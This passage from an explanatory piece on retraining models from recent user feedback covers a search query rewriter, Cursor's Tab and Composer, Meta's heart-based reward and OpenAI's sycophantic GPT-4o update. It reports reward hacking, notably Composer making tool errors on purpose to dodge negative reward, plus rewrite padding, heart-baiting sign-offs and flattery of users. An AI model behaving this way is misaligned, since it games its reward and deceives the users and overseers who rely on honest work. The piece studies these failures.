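| Model | Average reward | Rewrite scored higher than original query |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier pilot | 1.100 | 48.4% |
| Phase 1 | 1.144 | 50.5% |
| Phase 2 | 1.167 | 54.2% |
| Phase 3 | 1.192 | 56.1% |
| Phase 4 | 1.231 | 58.9% |

After that, the developers switched to weekly updates, each with a single phase that starts from the released model. Each candidate trains on one week's logs, and the system tests it on logs from the following week. If the test covers that whole week, the average training click is about ten and a half days old when the candidate goes live. The developers consider this fresh enough because the task of interpreting queries changes slowly.

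To replace the released model, a candidate must score higher on three reward measures and stay within limits on four other measures, which track how long, varied and predictable its rewrites are. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four that failed did so only on length, variety or predictability, so a test based on reward alone would have passed them.

During a pilot, the developers had already found a case of overoptimization by tracking the length of the rewrites, while the reward measures were still improving. The model had learned to append several possible meanings to a query, which raised its relevance to clicked videos. Its rewrites often hit the 30-token limit, but the relevance model received only the truncated text, so the reward didn't reflect the problem. The developers then added a small penalty to the reward for length and for hitting the limit. In a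 test on the same week of data, the penalty cut the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and relevance to clicked videos rose slightly.

Feedback can also become outdated when the model that scores the responses changes. The search engine got a new relevance model in early March. That week's candidate had trained on responses that were as fresh as usual but scored by the old model, and it was then tested with the new one. One reward measure jumped and another dropped sharply. Both returned to their usual range as later candidates trained on the new scores.

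In tests with live users, adding the rewriter significantly reduced how often people changed their query and searched again, though the paper doesn't give the size of the effect. These tests compared the search engine with and without the rewriter, and later with the rewriter in more ranking stages. They don't measure how much weekly retraining adds over leaving a good rewriter unchanged.

### Retraining within hours

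Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened the cycle to hours. It trains its coding models by reinforcement learning on users' actions rather than on preference pairs, but the rewards still reflect what people want.

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

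$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The update rule for Cursor's Tab model assumes that the suggestions come from the current policy, so Cursor releases each new version to users before computing the next update. Releasing a version and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This is feasible because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed, but users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want.

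Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the new version on a set of tests. In comparisons run with live users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

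They argue that speed matters because this feedback is noisy even when fresh, and older data would make overoptimization more likely. But they don't compare the five-hour cycle with a slower one, so the results support learning from users in general more than any particular schedule.

Fast retraining didn't prevent the model from exploiting the reward. At first, the system discarded every example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make these errors on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers found both problems and changed the rewards.

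The cycle may also slow down as models take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that users of future agents may check in every few hours or less often, which would make feedback rarer but more informative, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### What user ratings can reward

Recent feedback is useful only if it rewards the right behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's AI assistant would give a response a heart (a "Love reaction"). They chose this signal, which only about 0.1% of responses get, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later.

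Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions among real users. But none of those versions had been trained directly on this reward, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay accurate once a policy starts to optimize them.

Han and colleagues then trained the assistant on this reward along with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Love reactions from real users rose by 9.7% when predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1, and by 28% when the weight was 0.3. The assistant became noticeably more cheerful. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, although the paper's introduction describes both as maintained. With too much weight on hearts, the model also began to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the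 reward model had probably learned to associate goodbyes with hearts.

In a better-known case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

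OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report testing each change separately. The case is therefore good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive user data. Users' immediate reactions are a weak check on a model trained to earn similar reactions, because the training and the test can both favor the same flattery.

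The problem became clear within two days of the full release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began returning to the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It also announced changes to its process:

- Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when user tests look good.
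- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- The judgment of expert testers counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term feedback takes longer to arrive. Han and colleagues, for example, counted a user as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A company that released a new version every five hours would have released up to 67 more by the time it knew whether a user had been retained.
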